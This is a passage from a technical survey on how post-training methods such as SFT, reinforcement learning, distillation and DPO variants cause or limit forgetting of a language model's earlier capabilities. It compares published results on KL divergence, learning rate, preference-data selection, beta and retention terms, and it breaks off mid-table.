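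How much the network forgot about the clothing images depended almost entirely on how far it had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. One quadratic curve explained 96% of the variation in forgetting ($R^2 = 0.96$), whichever method had trained the network. In the language models, KL divergence explained 71% of the variation. This KL divergence averages over the original model's outputs, whereas the penalty in RLHF averages over the outputs of the model being trained. In the toy task, the RLHF direction predicted forgetting almost as well ($R^2 = 0.93$), but the size of the change in the network's weights predicted it much less accurately (0.34 to 0.58, depending on the measure).

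Two further results suggest that how close the trained model stays to the original matters more than which algorithm trained it. In the toy task, Shenfeld and colleagues found the fully accurate set of answers closest to the original network's and used it to label the SFT data. SFT then caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. SFT on answers from a model already trained with reinforcement learning matched that model's trade-off. Training on a fixed dataset can therefore limit forgetting if the resulting model stays close to the original, which is relevant to DPO because it usually uses a fixed dataset.

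*GFT* (2026) reports the same ordering in other experiments. SFT moved the model furthest from the base model and lowered its scores on general reasoning tests the most, while GRPO kept it close to the base model and preserved most of its ability.

### Why reinforcement learning might stay close

Shenfeld and colleagues also prove a theorem about rewards that are simply right or wrong. Under certain conditions, policy gradient methods, the family that includes PPO and GRPO, end at the fully correct policy closest to the starting one. An example with three answers shows what this means:

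| Answer | Correct | Starting probability | Closest correct policy | Another correct policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | Yes | 40% | 80% | 0% |
| B | Yes | 10% | 20% | 100% |
| C | No | 50% | 0% | 0% |

Both trained policies are always right. The first keeps A four times as likely as B and has a KL divergence of 0.69 from the starting policy. The second always answers B and has a KL divergence of 2.30. SFT would produce the second policy if every label happened to be B.

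The proof assumes that the policies the model can represent have a simple mathematical form, which neural networks generally lack, as Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge. It also assumes that the model refits itself almost exactly to its correct answers in each round, while real training takes small steps.

The theorem has a more serious limitation for RLHF, because reward models give graded scores. If B scores slightly higher than A, the policy with the highest average reward always answers B, however unlikely B was at the start. Training then has no set of equally good policies from which to pick the one nearest the starting model. The theorem therefore fits reinforcement learning on checkable answers much better than learning from human preferences, where staying close to the starting model depends more on the explicit KL penalty.

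### The test that included a preference loss

Reinforcement learning differs from SFT in two ways that could affect forgetting: the model writes its own training text, and training pushes wrong answers down. Shenfeld and colleagues separated the two by training on the chemistry questions with four methods:

| | Learns from correct answers only | Also pushes wrong answers down |
| --- | --- | --- |
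| **The model's own answers** | Simplified REINFORCE | GRPO |
| **Answers collected beforehand** | SFT | SimPO |

A simplified version of REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement learning algorithm, amounts to SFT on whichever of the model's current answers are correct. It caused about as little forgetting as GRPO, while SimPO, a relative of DPO, caused about as much as SFT. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to the source of the answers.

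SimPO's result doesn't settle whether the same is true of DPO. SimPO has no reference model, so its loss ignores how likely the two responses were at the start of training. DPO's reference model constrains training only loosely, but it may still limit forgetting.

The pairs were also unusually different from what the model would write itself. GPT-4o wrote the chosen answers, and the rejected ones were mistakes by another outside model, whereas Rafailov and colleagues' original DPO recipe samples both responses from the SFT model. The squeezing effect is also worst when training lowers the probability of text that the model would hardly ever write.

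Finally, the lowest learning rate for SimPO was $10^{-5}$, 50 times the rate that *CapTrack* used for DPO. The four-way test is good evidence that adding negative examples to SFT data does not prevent forgetting. But it did not include an online version of SimPO, with pairs from the current model, so it does not show whether fresh responses protect a model under a preference loss.

### How fresh the responses need to be

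Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026), in *Retaining by Doing*, reached a similar conclusion with different tasks. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on IFEval, MMLU or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. They then measured the average loss on the other tasks, a mathematics benchmark and two safety tests. The SFT responses came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. In the table, each entry gives the gain on the trained task followed by the loss elsewhere, in percentage points, and a negative loss is an improvement:

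| Model and task | SFT | REINFORCE | GRPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 8B, IFEval | 25.2 / 27.8 | 17.8 / 7.7 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Llama 8B, MMLU | 11.1 / 38.5 | 8.6 / −0.1 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| Llama 8B, Countdown | 25.5 / 36.4 | 7.5 / −0.8 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Qwen 7B, IFEval | 24.2 / 5.6 | 5.7 / 2.9 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, MMLU | 9.4 / 14.6 | 6.4 / −0.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Qwen 7B, Countdown | 10.4 / 29.2 | 11.9 / −0.1 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

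The last row is especially informative because SFT and REINFORCE gained about the same amount, but only SFT lost anything elsewhere. The damage to chat was even larger. After SFT on Countdown, the Llama model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 41.6% to zero, while after reinforcement learning it was 42.0%.

Removing the KL penalty from GRPO made little difference, except when Llama models were trained on IFEval. This suggests that something other than the penalty usually protects a model's capabilities in reinforcement learning, although these runs used checkable answers rather than a reward model that the policy could exploit.

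The experiments most relevant to DPO tested how recently the model must have written the responses it trains on. Chen and colleagues tried SFT on correct answers that the model had written before training began. This reduced forgetting in some cases, but forgetting remained severe. When the 1-billion-parameter Llama trained on its own MMLU answers, it lost 34.6 points on other tasks, more than the 28.9 it lost when trained on the larger model's answers. When the researchers had the model write new answers at the start of each pass through the data, it learned the task about as well as with ordinary SFT and forgot little or nothing. If the same is true of preference pairs, sampling them once from the reference model might not be enough to protect the model's capabilities, but refreshing them occasionally might be.

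#### Does distance explain it?

Chen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.52 between forgetting and KL divergence in their own runs. A straight line would therefore account for about 27% of the variation (0.52 squared), compared with 71% for Shenfeld and colleagues' curve. GRPO always had the smallest KL divergence and the least forgetting, but the relation was unreliable among the SFT runs. In the MMLU example above, the model that lost 34.6 points had a KL divergence of 39, while the one that lost 28.9 points had a divergence of 48.

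Pooling the tasks probably weakens the correlation. The same Llama model lost 24.2 points after SFT on Countdown, at a KL divergence of 1,255. A single line cannot fit both tasks when similar drops in score come with such different KL divergences. KL divergence still seems useful for comparing runs on one task, but these results give little reason to treat any particular value as safe.

Chen and colleagues offer another account, based on a simulation with bell curves. One curve represents what the model already knows, and another represents its attempt at the new task. Training on outside examples stretches the model's distribution to cover the new target, which draws probability away from old knowledge. Training on the model's own samples mostly moves the second curve and leaves the first alone. This advantage disappears if the model starts with only one curve, and it shrinks when the new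 target is far from anything the model already does. The simulation shows that this mechanism is possible, but it doesn't establish that language models work this way.

### A rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, also found an advantage for reinforcement learning but explain it differently. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that reads images on seven question-answering tasks in sequence. The table shows the average fall on each task from its best score during the sequence, and the final score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, when the prompt asked the model to reason first:

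| Method | Fall on trained tasks | MMLU-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | – | 47.5 |
| SFT | 10.4 | 30.6 |
| GRPO | 2.3 | 48.3 |
| RLOO | 2.1 | 45.1 |
| ReMax | 3.8 | 35.4 |

GRPO scores a model's answers to a question relative to one another, so when the answers are all right or all wrong, every score is zero and the model does not change. Lai and colleagues think this protects the model, because it learns only from questions it gets right some of the time, while SFT pulls it towards the given answer every time.

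Chen and colleagues reject this kind of explanation because REINFORCE caused little forgetting even though it doesn't compare answers within a group. That test is not quite decisive, because if a wrong answer earns zero, REINFORCE also makes no change when every answer is wrong, and so it too skips questions that are too hard. But SFT on the model's own correct answers also skips these questions and still caused a lot of forgetting, so skipping them can't be enough to prevent it.

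ReMax and RLOO are reinforcement learning algorithms that also train on the model's own answers, yet the model trained with ReMax lost 12.1 points on MMLU-Pro. Training on its own answers therefore did not guarantee that the model would keep its capabilities. It gained a point on the same benchmark when it was not asked to reason, so the loss may lie in how it reasons when asked rather than in what it knows.

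The comparison with SFT has another weakness. Lai and colleagues used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for SFT and $10^{-6}$ for reinforcement learning, so some of the difference in forgetting could come from SFT's higher learning rate.

### The role of the learning rate

In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning*, Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tried to isolate the effect of which model writes the training responses. They used distillation, in which a small student model learns to match the next-token probabilities of a larger teacher. The teacher can compute these probabilities for any text, so either model can write the responses while the rest of the training stays the same. The main students were 1-billion-parameter Llama models, which learned medical, scientific and arithmetic reasoning from 8-billion-parameter teachers.

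Piskorz and colleagues independently varied who wrote the responses, the learning rate, and the direction of the KL divergence between student and teacher. They measured forgetting on seven other benchmarks. Average performance changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. Who wrote the responses made much less difference. In a finer sweep of learning rates on one task, students trained on the teacher's text forgot slightly less than those trained on their own in nearly every comparison.

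Students could learn about as much at the low learning rate as at the high one. With the KL divergence weighted by the teacher's probabilities, they averaged 71% to 73% on the trained tasks at both rates, regardless of who wrote the responses. Students trained on fresh responses of their own did, however, do better on a harder version of the arithmetic puzzles.

The learning rate also matters outside distillation. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) describes SFT on a Mistral model at $10^{-5}$ instead of $10^{-6}$. The model's helpfulness score fell sharply, although its KL divergence from the base model was only slightly higher. This also suggests that distance from the base model alone doesn't determine the damage.

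The learning rate cannot explain all the earlier results, because not every study favoured reinforcement learning in this way:

| Study | Offline training | Training on own outputs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lai and colleagues | $10^{-5}$ | $10^{-6}$ |
| Shenfeld and colleagues | $10^{-5}$ to $9 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ to $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
| Chen and colleagues, 1–1.5B models | $10^{-4}$ | $10^{-4}$ |
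| Chen and colleagues, 7–8B models | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| Piskorz and colleagues | $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |

In Chen and colleagues' runs, the same learning rate led to severe forgetting under SFT and almost none under GRPO. When SFT used the model's own answers, lowering the learning rate from $10^{-4}$ to $10^{-5}$ reduced forgetting, but the model failed to reach the same score on the new task, even with five times as many passes through the data. Piskorz and colleagues' student models may have avoided this problem because the teacher supplies a probability for every possible token, far more information than a single example response provides.

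Another difference between distillation and reinforcement learning could reconcile the findings. In distillation, the student is trained to match the same teacher whoever writes the text, so both versions aim for roughly the same final model. In reinforcement learning, the model's own samples help to determine the final model. If forgetting depends on what that final model is, as Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments suggest, the source of the text should matter less in distillation. On-policy data may therefore protect a model only when it changes what the model finally learns.

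Some evidence from distillation, however, suggests that learning from its own outputs does protect a model's capabilities. In *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026), a model acts as its own teacher while learning to program. Training on the student's own attempts led to less forgetting than SFT on the teacher's successful answers. But switching to SFT changes the objective as well as the data, whereas Piskorz and colleagues held the objective fixed. Their experiment was also limited, since the students had at most 1.5 billion parameters and most of the responses were only about 100 tokens long.

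### What the evidence says about DPO

*CapTrack* found that DPO caused much less forgetting than SFT, although both used offline data. This suggests that offline data alone is not enough to cause severe forgetting. The paper's main experiments covered seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters, trained on legal or medical data. In a controlled comparison, the two methods had the same number of examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. Average performance across a broad set of capabilities and behaviours fell by 2.71% after DPO and by 12.66% after SFT.

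Both methods used fixed datasets, so on-policy sampling cannot explain the gap. The reference model and the partial cancellation between the chosen and rejected responses may have helped. The published settings also include a retention term, so this was not quite plain DPO. Two methods with the same learning rate may not learn the same amount, but in the main runs the researchers chose the rates so that both methods reached similar performance in the new domain, and DPO's average loss was still only 2.43%.

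*Thomson* (2026) found that SFT could quickly damage general abilities even when the data included general examples, and used two stages of offline DPO to prepare its model for reinforcement learning. It cites earlier work for the claim that DPO forgets less, so this choice adds little independent evidence.

Offline DPO and SimPO gave nearly opposite results relative to SFT. The two experiments differed in the reference model, the retention term, the source of the pairs and the learning rate, any of which could explain this. It would be wrong to treat all offline preference methods as equally prone to forgetting.

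There is little direct evidence on whether online DPO causes less forgetting than offline DPO. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) compares offline DPO with an iterative version on six general benchmarks, including MMLU, GSM8K and IFEval, and reports that online methods did better overall. This is encouraging for online DPO, but the comparison does not match the models on alignment gain or on distance from the reference model. The better scores could also come from the model learning more from fresh responses rather than forgetting less. The main comparison by Lanchantin and colleagues, which showed a large advantage for online DPO in chat, did not measure forgetting because it scored each model on the kind of task it had trained on.

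Fresh responses from the model may matter more in DPO than in distillation, because a teacher's probabilities specify the distribution the student should learn, while preference pairs specify it only partly. Offline DPO also can't detect when probability shifts to bad text outside its dataset. Fresh pairs would reveal at least some of these shifts. They need not be fully up to date, since Chen and colleagues' models benefited from new responses generated once per pass.

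A proper test would train offline and online DPO with the same reward model and reference model, try several learning rates for each, and compare how far scores on unrelated benchmarks fall at equal alignment gain. Until someone runs this test, lowering the learning rate is the easier first remedy for a DPO model that is losing capability, because it requires no new responses. If the model then learns too little from the preference data, building new pairs from its current responses is a reasonable next step.

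## Does the choice of preference data change the cost?

A developer who cannot generate new responses can still choose which existing preference pairs to train on. Kim and colleagues found that this choice can change the alignment tax by several points, even between training sets of the same size. Training on pairs about mathematics can also raise a model's mathematics scores, while training only on pairs about chat can lower them.

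### What the full dataset cost

Kim and colleagues ran DPO on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of comparisons that the original DPO paper also used. It has separate parts for helpfulness (43,835 training pairs) and harmlessness (42,537). They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, for three passes over the data at $\beta = 0.1$. They measured capability as the average score on MMLU, IFEval, ARC-Challenge, HumanEval and GSM8K.

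After training on the full harmlessness data, Llama lost an average of 5.42 points, with losses on every benchmark, from 3.1 points on MMLU to 8.3 on GSM8K. Qwen lost only 1.49 points on average. Its largest loss was also on GSM8K, at 3.3 points, although harmlessness has little to do with arithmetic.

### Three ways to score a pair

Kim and colleagues tried to identify harmful pairs before training. Their first score uses the reference margin, which compares the average log-probability per token that the reference model gives to each response:

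$$\Delta p_{\mathrm{ref}} = \frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x) - \frac{1}{|y_l|}\log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in a response. A large positive value means the model already favours the chosen response, so it has little to learn from the pair. DPO still strengthens that preference, because its loss measures only change from the reference model. A large negative value means the model strongly favours the rejected response, and reversing that preference takes a large change to its parameters.

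Large positive and large negative margins therefore both count as risky, but not equally. For Llama, the risk score is 0.75 times a positive margin or 0.25 times the size of a negative one, so a margin of +0.8 scores 0.6 and a margin of −0.8 scores 0.2. Kim and colleagues chose these weights because positive margins did more harm in their experiments.

The second score uses the difference in length, $\Delta\ell = |y_w| - |y_l|$. DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response, so length affects its margin directly. Let $\bar r_w$ and $\bar r_l$ be the average log-probability gained per token in the chosen and rejected responses, $\bar r$ the mean of the two, and $\bar\ell$ the mean length. The margin, before multiplying by $\beta$, is then

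$$m = \bar r\,\Delta\ell + (\bar r_w - \bar r_l)\,\bar\ell$$

Suppose the chosen response has 200 tokens and the rejected one has 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.02. The margin grows by $0.02 \times (200 - 100) = 2$, so the loss falls even though the model has not learned to tell the two responses apart. Pairs with very different lengths can therefore cause large updates that teach the model little about preferences.

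The third score measures the word overlap of the pair's prompt and chosen response with a sample of capability data, giving more weight to rare words. Kim and colleagues argue that pairs with vocabulary similar to the capability data change the same parameters as that data, so the two kinds of learning interfere with each other.

The BALIGN method puts the three scores on a common scale, adds them up and keeps the 5% of pairs with the lowest total. For Qwen, it gives word overlap double weight. Scoring a pair requires at most one pass through the reference model, so selection takes little compute compared with training.

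### Testing the scores separately

Kim and colleagues sorted the pairs by each score in turn, split them into five equal groups and trained a separate copy of Llama on each group. Each entry gives the alignment tax followed by the alignment gain, in percentage points:

| Group | Reference margin | Length difference | Word overlap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest risk | 0.08 / 3.33 | 0.38 / 3.20 | 0.95 / 3.80 |
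| Second | 0.37 / 3.46 | 0.82 / 2.95 | 1.43 / 3.93 |
| Third | 0.52 / 4.02 | 1.77 / 2.26 | 0.73 / 3.42 |
| Fourth | 0.84 / 3.33 | 1.35 / 3.20 | 0.84 / 2.61 |
| Highest risk | 3.48 / 1.75 | 2.19 / 3.12 | 0.85 / 1.67 |

The groups are the same size, so the amount of data cannot explain the differences. The reference margin is the best predictor of damage, with a tax of 0.08 points in the lowest-risk fifth and 3.48 in the highest. The model also learned least about preferences from the highest-risk fifth. Most of the increase comes between the fourth and fifth groups, so a minority of pairs may cause most of the harm. The obvious next experiment would be to drop only that fifth and train on the rest, but Kim and colleagues tested much smaller subsets instead.

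Length difference predicts the tax less consistently. Word overlap predicts the alignment gain but not the tax, so this test does not support the idea that pairs with little overlap preserve the model's other abilities. The overlap score is still useful, because when Kim and colleagues removed it, Llama's gain on helpfulness fell from 4.61 to 2.39 points, which was less than its gain from a random sample.

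### Better pairs or just less training?

Keeping 5% of the harmlessness pairs leaves about 2,100 of them and cuts training from roughly 1,000 steps to 50. Any subset of that size might do less damage. Kim and colleagues therefore also trained on a random 5%, which separates the effect of selection from that of using less data. Each entry again gives the tax followed by the gain:

| Model and data | All pairs | Random 5% | Selected 5% |
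| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, harmlessness | 5.42 / 8.67 | 1.08 / 7.00 | 0.93 / 10.82 |
| Llama, helpfulness | 5.35 / 3.76 | 2.09 / 3.16 | 0.86 / 4.61 |
| Qwen, harmlessness | 1.49 / 8.06 | 0.70 / 3.46 | 0.13 / 8.37 |
| Qwen, helpfulness | 2.31 / 3.33 | 1.13 / 1.92 | 0.38 / 3.39 |

For Llama on harmlessness, nearly all of the reduction in the alignment tax came from using less data. Selecting which data to use lowered the tax by only another 0.15 points, about as much as one extra correct answer on HumanEval, but it did improve the alignment gain.

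In the other three rows, selection accounts for 27% to 42% of the total reduction in tax. Most of that comes from HumanEval, where the selected subsets solved nine, five and four more of the 164 problems than the random ones, differences small enough that they could be luck. GSM8K is better evidence, because the selected subset beat the random one by 0.7 to 2.4 points in all four rows. But on IFEval the selected subset did worse than the random one in three of the four.

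The strongest evidence that selection matters is a comparison between BALIGN and Selective DPO, which trains auxiliary models and keeps the pairs on which they have the lowest loss. With 5% of the harmlessness data, Selective DPO gave Llama a gain of 10.53 points, almost the same as BALIGN's 10.82, but its alignment tax was 5.41 points, compared with 0.93 for BALIGN. The two subsets had the same number of pairs, so a small dataset does not by itself keep the tax low. One possible reason for the difference is that low-loss pairs are often those the reference model already ranks correctly, which BALIGN treats as the riskiest.

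Kim and colleagues tested nine existing selection methods, and for Llama on harmlessness, all nine reduced capability more than random sampling did. Methods that select pairs for alignment also differ in which pairs they treat as useful. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) favours pairs that an already aligned model barely separates, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, favour pairs that the current model has not yet fitted. Both rules favour hard pairs, whereas Selective DPO favours easy ones.

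BALIGN's results have several limitations. Both models have 7 to 8 billion parameters, and all the pairs come from one preference dataset. Kim and colleagues tuned the weights in the scores on held-out data, while random sampling has nothing to tune. They also used a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$, 25 times the rate for DPO in *CapTrack*, so training on the full dataset might have done less damage at a lower rate.

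Preference accuracy, the alignment measure, also predicts win rates poorly. Even the best Llama model ranked only 56% of the harmlessness test pairs correctly.

### Pairs that reward correct reasoning

Preference data can also teach a capability directly. In *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-2-70B-Chat write 30 solutions to each of about 7,500 GSM8K training problems, and used a program to check the final answers. They then built about ten pairs per problem, each with a correct solution as the chosen response and an incorrect one as the rejected response. The model trained on these pairs then wrote new solutions for the next round.

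Accuracy on the GSM8K test set rose from 55.6% to 73.1% after one round and 81.6% after four. The same method raised ARC-Challenge from 77.8% to 86.7% and MATH from 12.5% to 20.8%. The loss included a retention term. Without it, DPO on the first-round pairs reached only 61.8% on GSM8K, less than the 65.2% from SFT on the correct solutions alone. The model was trained on these tasks, so the gains do not show whether it kept its other abilities.

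Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, found that sampling more attempts per problem brings diminishing returns in iterative DPO for mathematics and raises the risk that the checking program will accept a bad solution. Their alternative corrects failed attempts and checks the corrected solutions before making pairs. It matched or beat a method that samples 16 attempts per problem, and used about a fifth as much computing.

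It is less clear what a model learns from such pairs. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on four kinds of pair: correct over incorrect, correct over correct, incorrect over incorrect, and incorrect over correct. All four raised its average mathematics score, from about 71.1% to between 71.9% and 73.0%. Correct over incorrect did best, but by only 1.1 points over the worst. Scores on science and technical questions stayed level or rose.

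Lee and colleagues conclude that the quality of the reasoning matters more than whether the final answer is right. But the gains are small, and if reversed labels also help, some of the improvement may come from something all four datasets share, such as practice with the answer format.

The same study found that the chosen responses need not come from a stronger model. DPO on pairs from two weak models, with 7 and 3 billion parameters, worked about as well as DPO on checked solutions from DeepSeek's R1, although SFT on the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions made the trained model worse. These results are hard to reconcile with *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025), which reports that DPO's performance depends mainly on the quality of the chosen responses and less on that of the rejected ones.

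#### When the pairs teach style instead

Always taking the chosen response from one model and the rejected response from a weaker one is cheap, because nobody has to judge the answers. Ettinger and colleagues used this method for the Olmo 3 Think models, which mostly improved. But Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, show how it can go wrong. If the stronger model shows some habit of style in a share $p_c$ of its responses and the weaker one in a share $p_r$, that habit alone predicts the label with accuracy

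$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

For example, if one model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the other 30%, the policy can identify the chosen response 75% of the time from bullet points alone. Collecting more pairs from the same two models does not remove the shortcut.

Curci and colleagues compared this kind of data with pairs drawn from many models and ranked by a judge model, using the same prompts to train a 1-billion-parameter Olmo 2 model. The data from many models raised its average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, with a gain of 6.29 on GSM8K, one of the four. Data from single pairs of models lowered the average by 0.14 points. Using more models without a judge recovered some of the difference for most of the models they trained. Olmo 3's success suggests that the shortcut does not always dominate, though its developers combined both kinds of data for the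 Instruct models.

### Mixing alignment and capability data

If chat data damages mathematics and mathematics data improves it, a developer might simply train on both. Lanchantin and colleagues tested this with online DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. GPT-4o judged the two chat tests, and AMC23 is a set of competition problems:

| Training data | Math500 | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
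| None | 47.4 | 23.7 | 32.0 | 27.8 |
| Chat only | 35.0 | 15.0 | 62.8 | 50.4 |
| Mathematics only | 58.7 | 32.9 | 36.2 | 34.9 |
| Both together | 57.3 | 31.7 | 65.6 | 57.1 |
| Chat, then mathematics | 54.7 | 30.4 | 71.9 | 62.3 |
| Mathematics, then chat | 33.3 | 13.2 | 78.8 | 61.2 |

Training on chat data alone lowered the model's Math500 score by 12.4 points, even though the data was on-policy, meaning the model generated fresh responses as it trained. Training on chat and mathematics data together kept nearly all the mathematics gain and did slightly better at chat than chat data alone. When the two were used in sequence, a final round of chat training wiped out everything the model had learned from the mathematics data. The experiment did not test abilities that neither dataset covered, such as programming.

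Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, found a similar pattern with offline DPO. They trained SFT versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B on five public datasets, using the same recipe for each. A dataset containing only programming pairs raised Llama's HumanEval score from 57.9 to 70.7 but lowered ARC-Challenge from 55.0 to 45.1 and HellaSwag from 60.4 to 53.4. Llama's average over 14 benchmarks rose only from 50.09 to 50.16, which hid both the gain and the losses. Qwen made a similar gain in programming and lost much less elsewhere. It also lost less than Llama in Kim and colleagues' experiments.

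They then built a mixture from all five datasets, removing poorly written prompts and pairs where a reward model disagreed with the label. Such pairs made up 20% to 30% of four of the datasets. This first version improved the average score but did worse than the best existing dataset on programming and instruction following. Adding back 17,000 mathematics and programming pairs and 3,000 general ones fixed this. The final mixture was 30% smaller than the best existing dataset, and both models trained on it scored higher than their SFT versions on all 14 benchmarks. However, Djuhera and colleagues chose what to add after seeing the scores on these same benchmarks, so the mixture may protect other abilities less well.

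## Which changes to the objective or the procedure reduce the cost?

A developer can also keep the data and change how training uses it. Such a change is useful only if it keeps more capability than ordinary DPO at the same alignment gain. Averaging the weights of two models and projecting gradients have both done this in experiments. For most changes to the DPO loss, the published evidence covers win rates or accuracy on the trained task.

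### Raising β

A higher $\beta$ should let the model fit the preferences with less drift from the reference model. The implicit reward margin is $\beta h$, where $h$ is the log-probability that training has added to the chosen response minus the amount it has added to the rejected one. A margin of 3 therefore requires $h = 30$ at $\beta = 0.1$ but only $h = 6$ at $\beta = 0.5$.

*SimPO* (2024), which introduced a loss discussed below, reports that when DPO was used on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, the KL divergence fell as $\beta$ rose, but smaller values of $\beta$ could give a higher win rate on AlpacaEval 2. Part of that advantage comes from length, because models trained with a smaller $\beta$ write longer answers, which judges often favour. But in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), a length penalty made models trained at 0.01 and 0.05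 write answers as short as those of models trained at 0.5, and their win rates were still higher. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) found, however, that a $\beta$ that is too small can degrade the model.

$\beta$ also changes the speed of training. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, points out that the loss pushes on $h$ with a strength of $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h)$, which is $\beta/2$ at the start. If training in effect stops once this push falls below some threshold $\tau$, the final gap is

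$$h^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right)$$

With $\tau = 0.0006$, about the value that fits Kruzhilov's runs, the gap is 424 at $\beta = 0.002$, 275 at 0.01 and 51 at 0.1. Below $\beta = 0.0012$ the push is too weak from the start, and the model hardly moves. Experiments on a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters showed the same pattern, with drift close to zero at the smallest values of $\beta$, peaking at 0.83 per token at $\beta = 0.002$, and falling to 0.54 at 0.01. These experiments used plain gradient descent. AdamW, the usual optimiser for language models, rescales each step and partly hides the effect until $\beta$ is very small. At common settings such as 0.1, raising $\beta$ should still reduce drift.

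Validation loss is a poor guide to choosing $\beta$ and the learning rate. Kruzhilov compared $\beta = 0.01$ with $\beta = 0.02$ at half the learning rate. The two runs had almost the same validation loss, but their KL divergences differed by a factor of about 3 and their win rates on AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 points.

There is less evidence about capability. In the Tülu 3 experiments with length-normalised DPO, the highest $\beta$ removed the loss in the average benchmark score but produced no net gain. A higher $\beta$ may not protect every ability. In Pollanen's sweep, Mistral's score on questions containing a negation fell from 4.25 to 2.02 as $\beta$ rose from 0.0005 to 0.1, although only two probes tested this ability.

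These results suggest that changing $\beta$ mostly trades alignment against capability. A more selective penalty might do better. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) adjusts the penalty separately for each preference pair, and reports better performance at the same KL divergence than TR-DPO, a variant that updates the reference model during training. That comparison did not measure the alignment tax.

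### Adding a retention term

A retention term counters likelihood displacement by adding an SFT loss on the chosen response:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{|y_w|}\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\right]$$

Some versions leave out the division by length. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (2024) shows that adding such a term amounts to minimising the DPO loss while keeping the average log-probability of the chosen responses above a floor. A larger $\lambda$ corresponds to a higher floor. SFT terms were in use before they were added to DPO. SLiC-HF and RRHF, two ranking methods from about the same time as DPO, both included one, according to the survey by Liu and colleagues.

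The balance between DPO and the retention term depends heavily on $\lambda$ and on whether the term is divided by response length. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO pushes on each pair with a strength of 0.05 at the start and about 0.005 once the margin reaches 3. For a 200-token response and $\lambda = 1$, the retention term pushes the chosen response up with a constant strength of $1/200 = 0.005$, which is a tenth of DPO's strength at the start and about the same once the margin reaches 3. Without the division by length, its strength would be 1, or 20 times DPO's initial push, and training would mostly be SFT. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) argues more generally that a weight large enough to fully correct DPO's shortcomings lets the SFT loss dominate. *3D-Properties* (2024) notes that the SFT push continues even when the rejected response has almost no probability left.

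In GSM8K experiments by Pang and colleagues, adding a negative log-likelihood term to the DPO loss raised accuracy on the trained task. The chosen solutions became less likely under plain DPO and more likely with the added term. SFT on the chosen solutions could not replace the combined loss, because it made the rejected solutions almost as likely as the chosen ones.

In Yuan's study, routing accuracy fell by 30 points despite a retention term, which suggests that the term's protection can be narrow. The log-probability per token of the correct answers to the test questions fell by 0.15 in extraction, 1.04 in tool calling and 1.47 in routing. A fall of 1.47 leaves a token with about 23% of its earlier probability. The term adds almost no computation, since DPO already calculates the required log-probability, but it acts directly only on the chosen text.

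### Limiting the margin or penalising displacement

IPO keeps margins from growing without limit by using a squared loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(h - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

At $\beta = 0.1$ the target is $h = 5$, and the loss pushes the model back if the gap grows beyond that. But IPO limits only the difference between the two responses, so both can still lose probability.

DPO-Positive, a method from Pal and colleagues, targets displacement instead. It subtracts a penalty from the margin whenever the chosen response is less likely than under the reference model:

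$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[h - \lambda \max\left(0,\; \log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}\right)\right]\right)$$

Unlike a retention term, this penalty falls to zero once the chosen response is at least as likely as it was at the start of training, so it does not keep training the model to imitate that response.

The two policies from the earlier example of displacement show the difference. Policy A raised the chosen response's log-probability by 2 and lowered the rejected one's by 2. Policy B lowered them by 5 and 9. Both have $h = 4$. With $\beta = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$ and responses of 40 tokens, the losses are:

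| Loss | Reference model | Policy A | Policy B |
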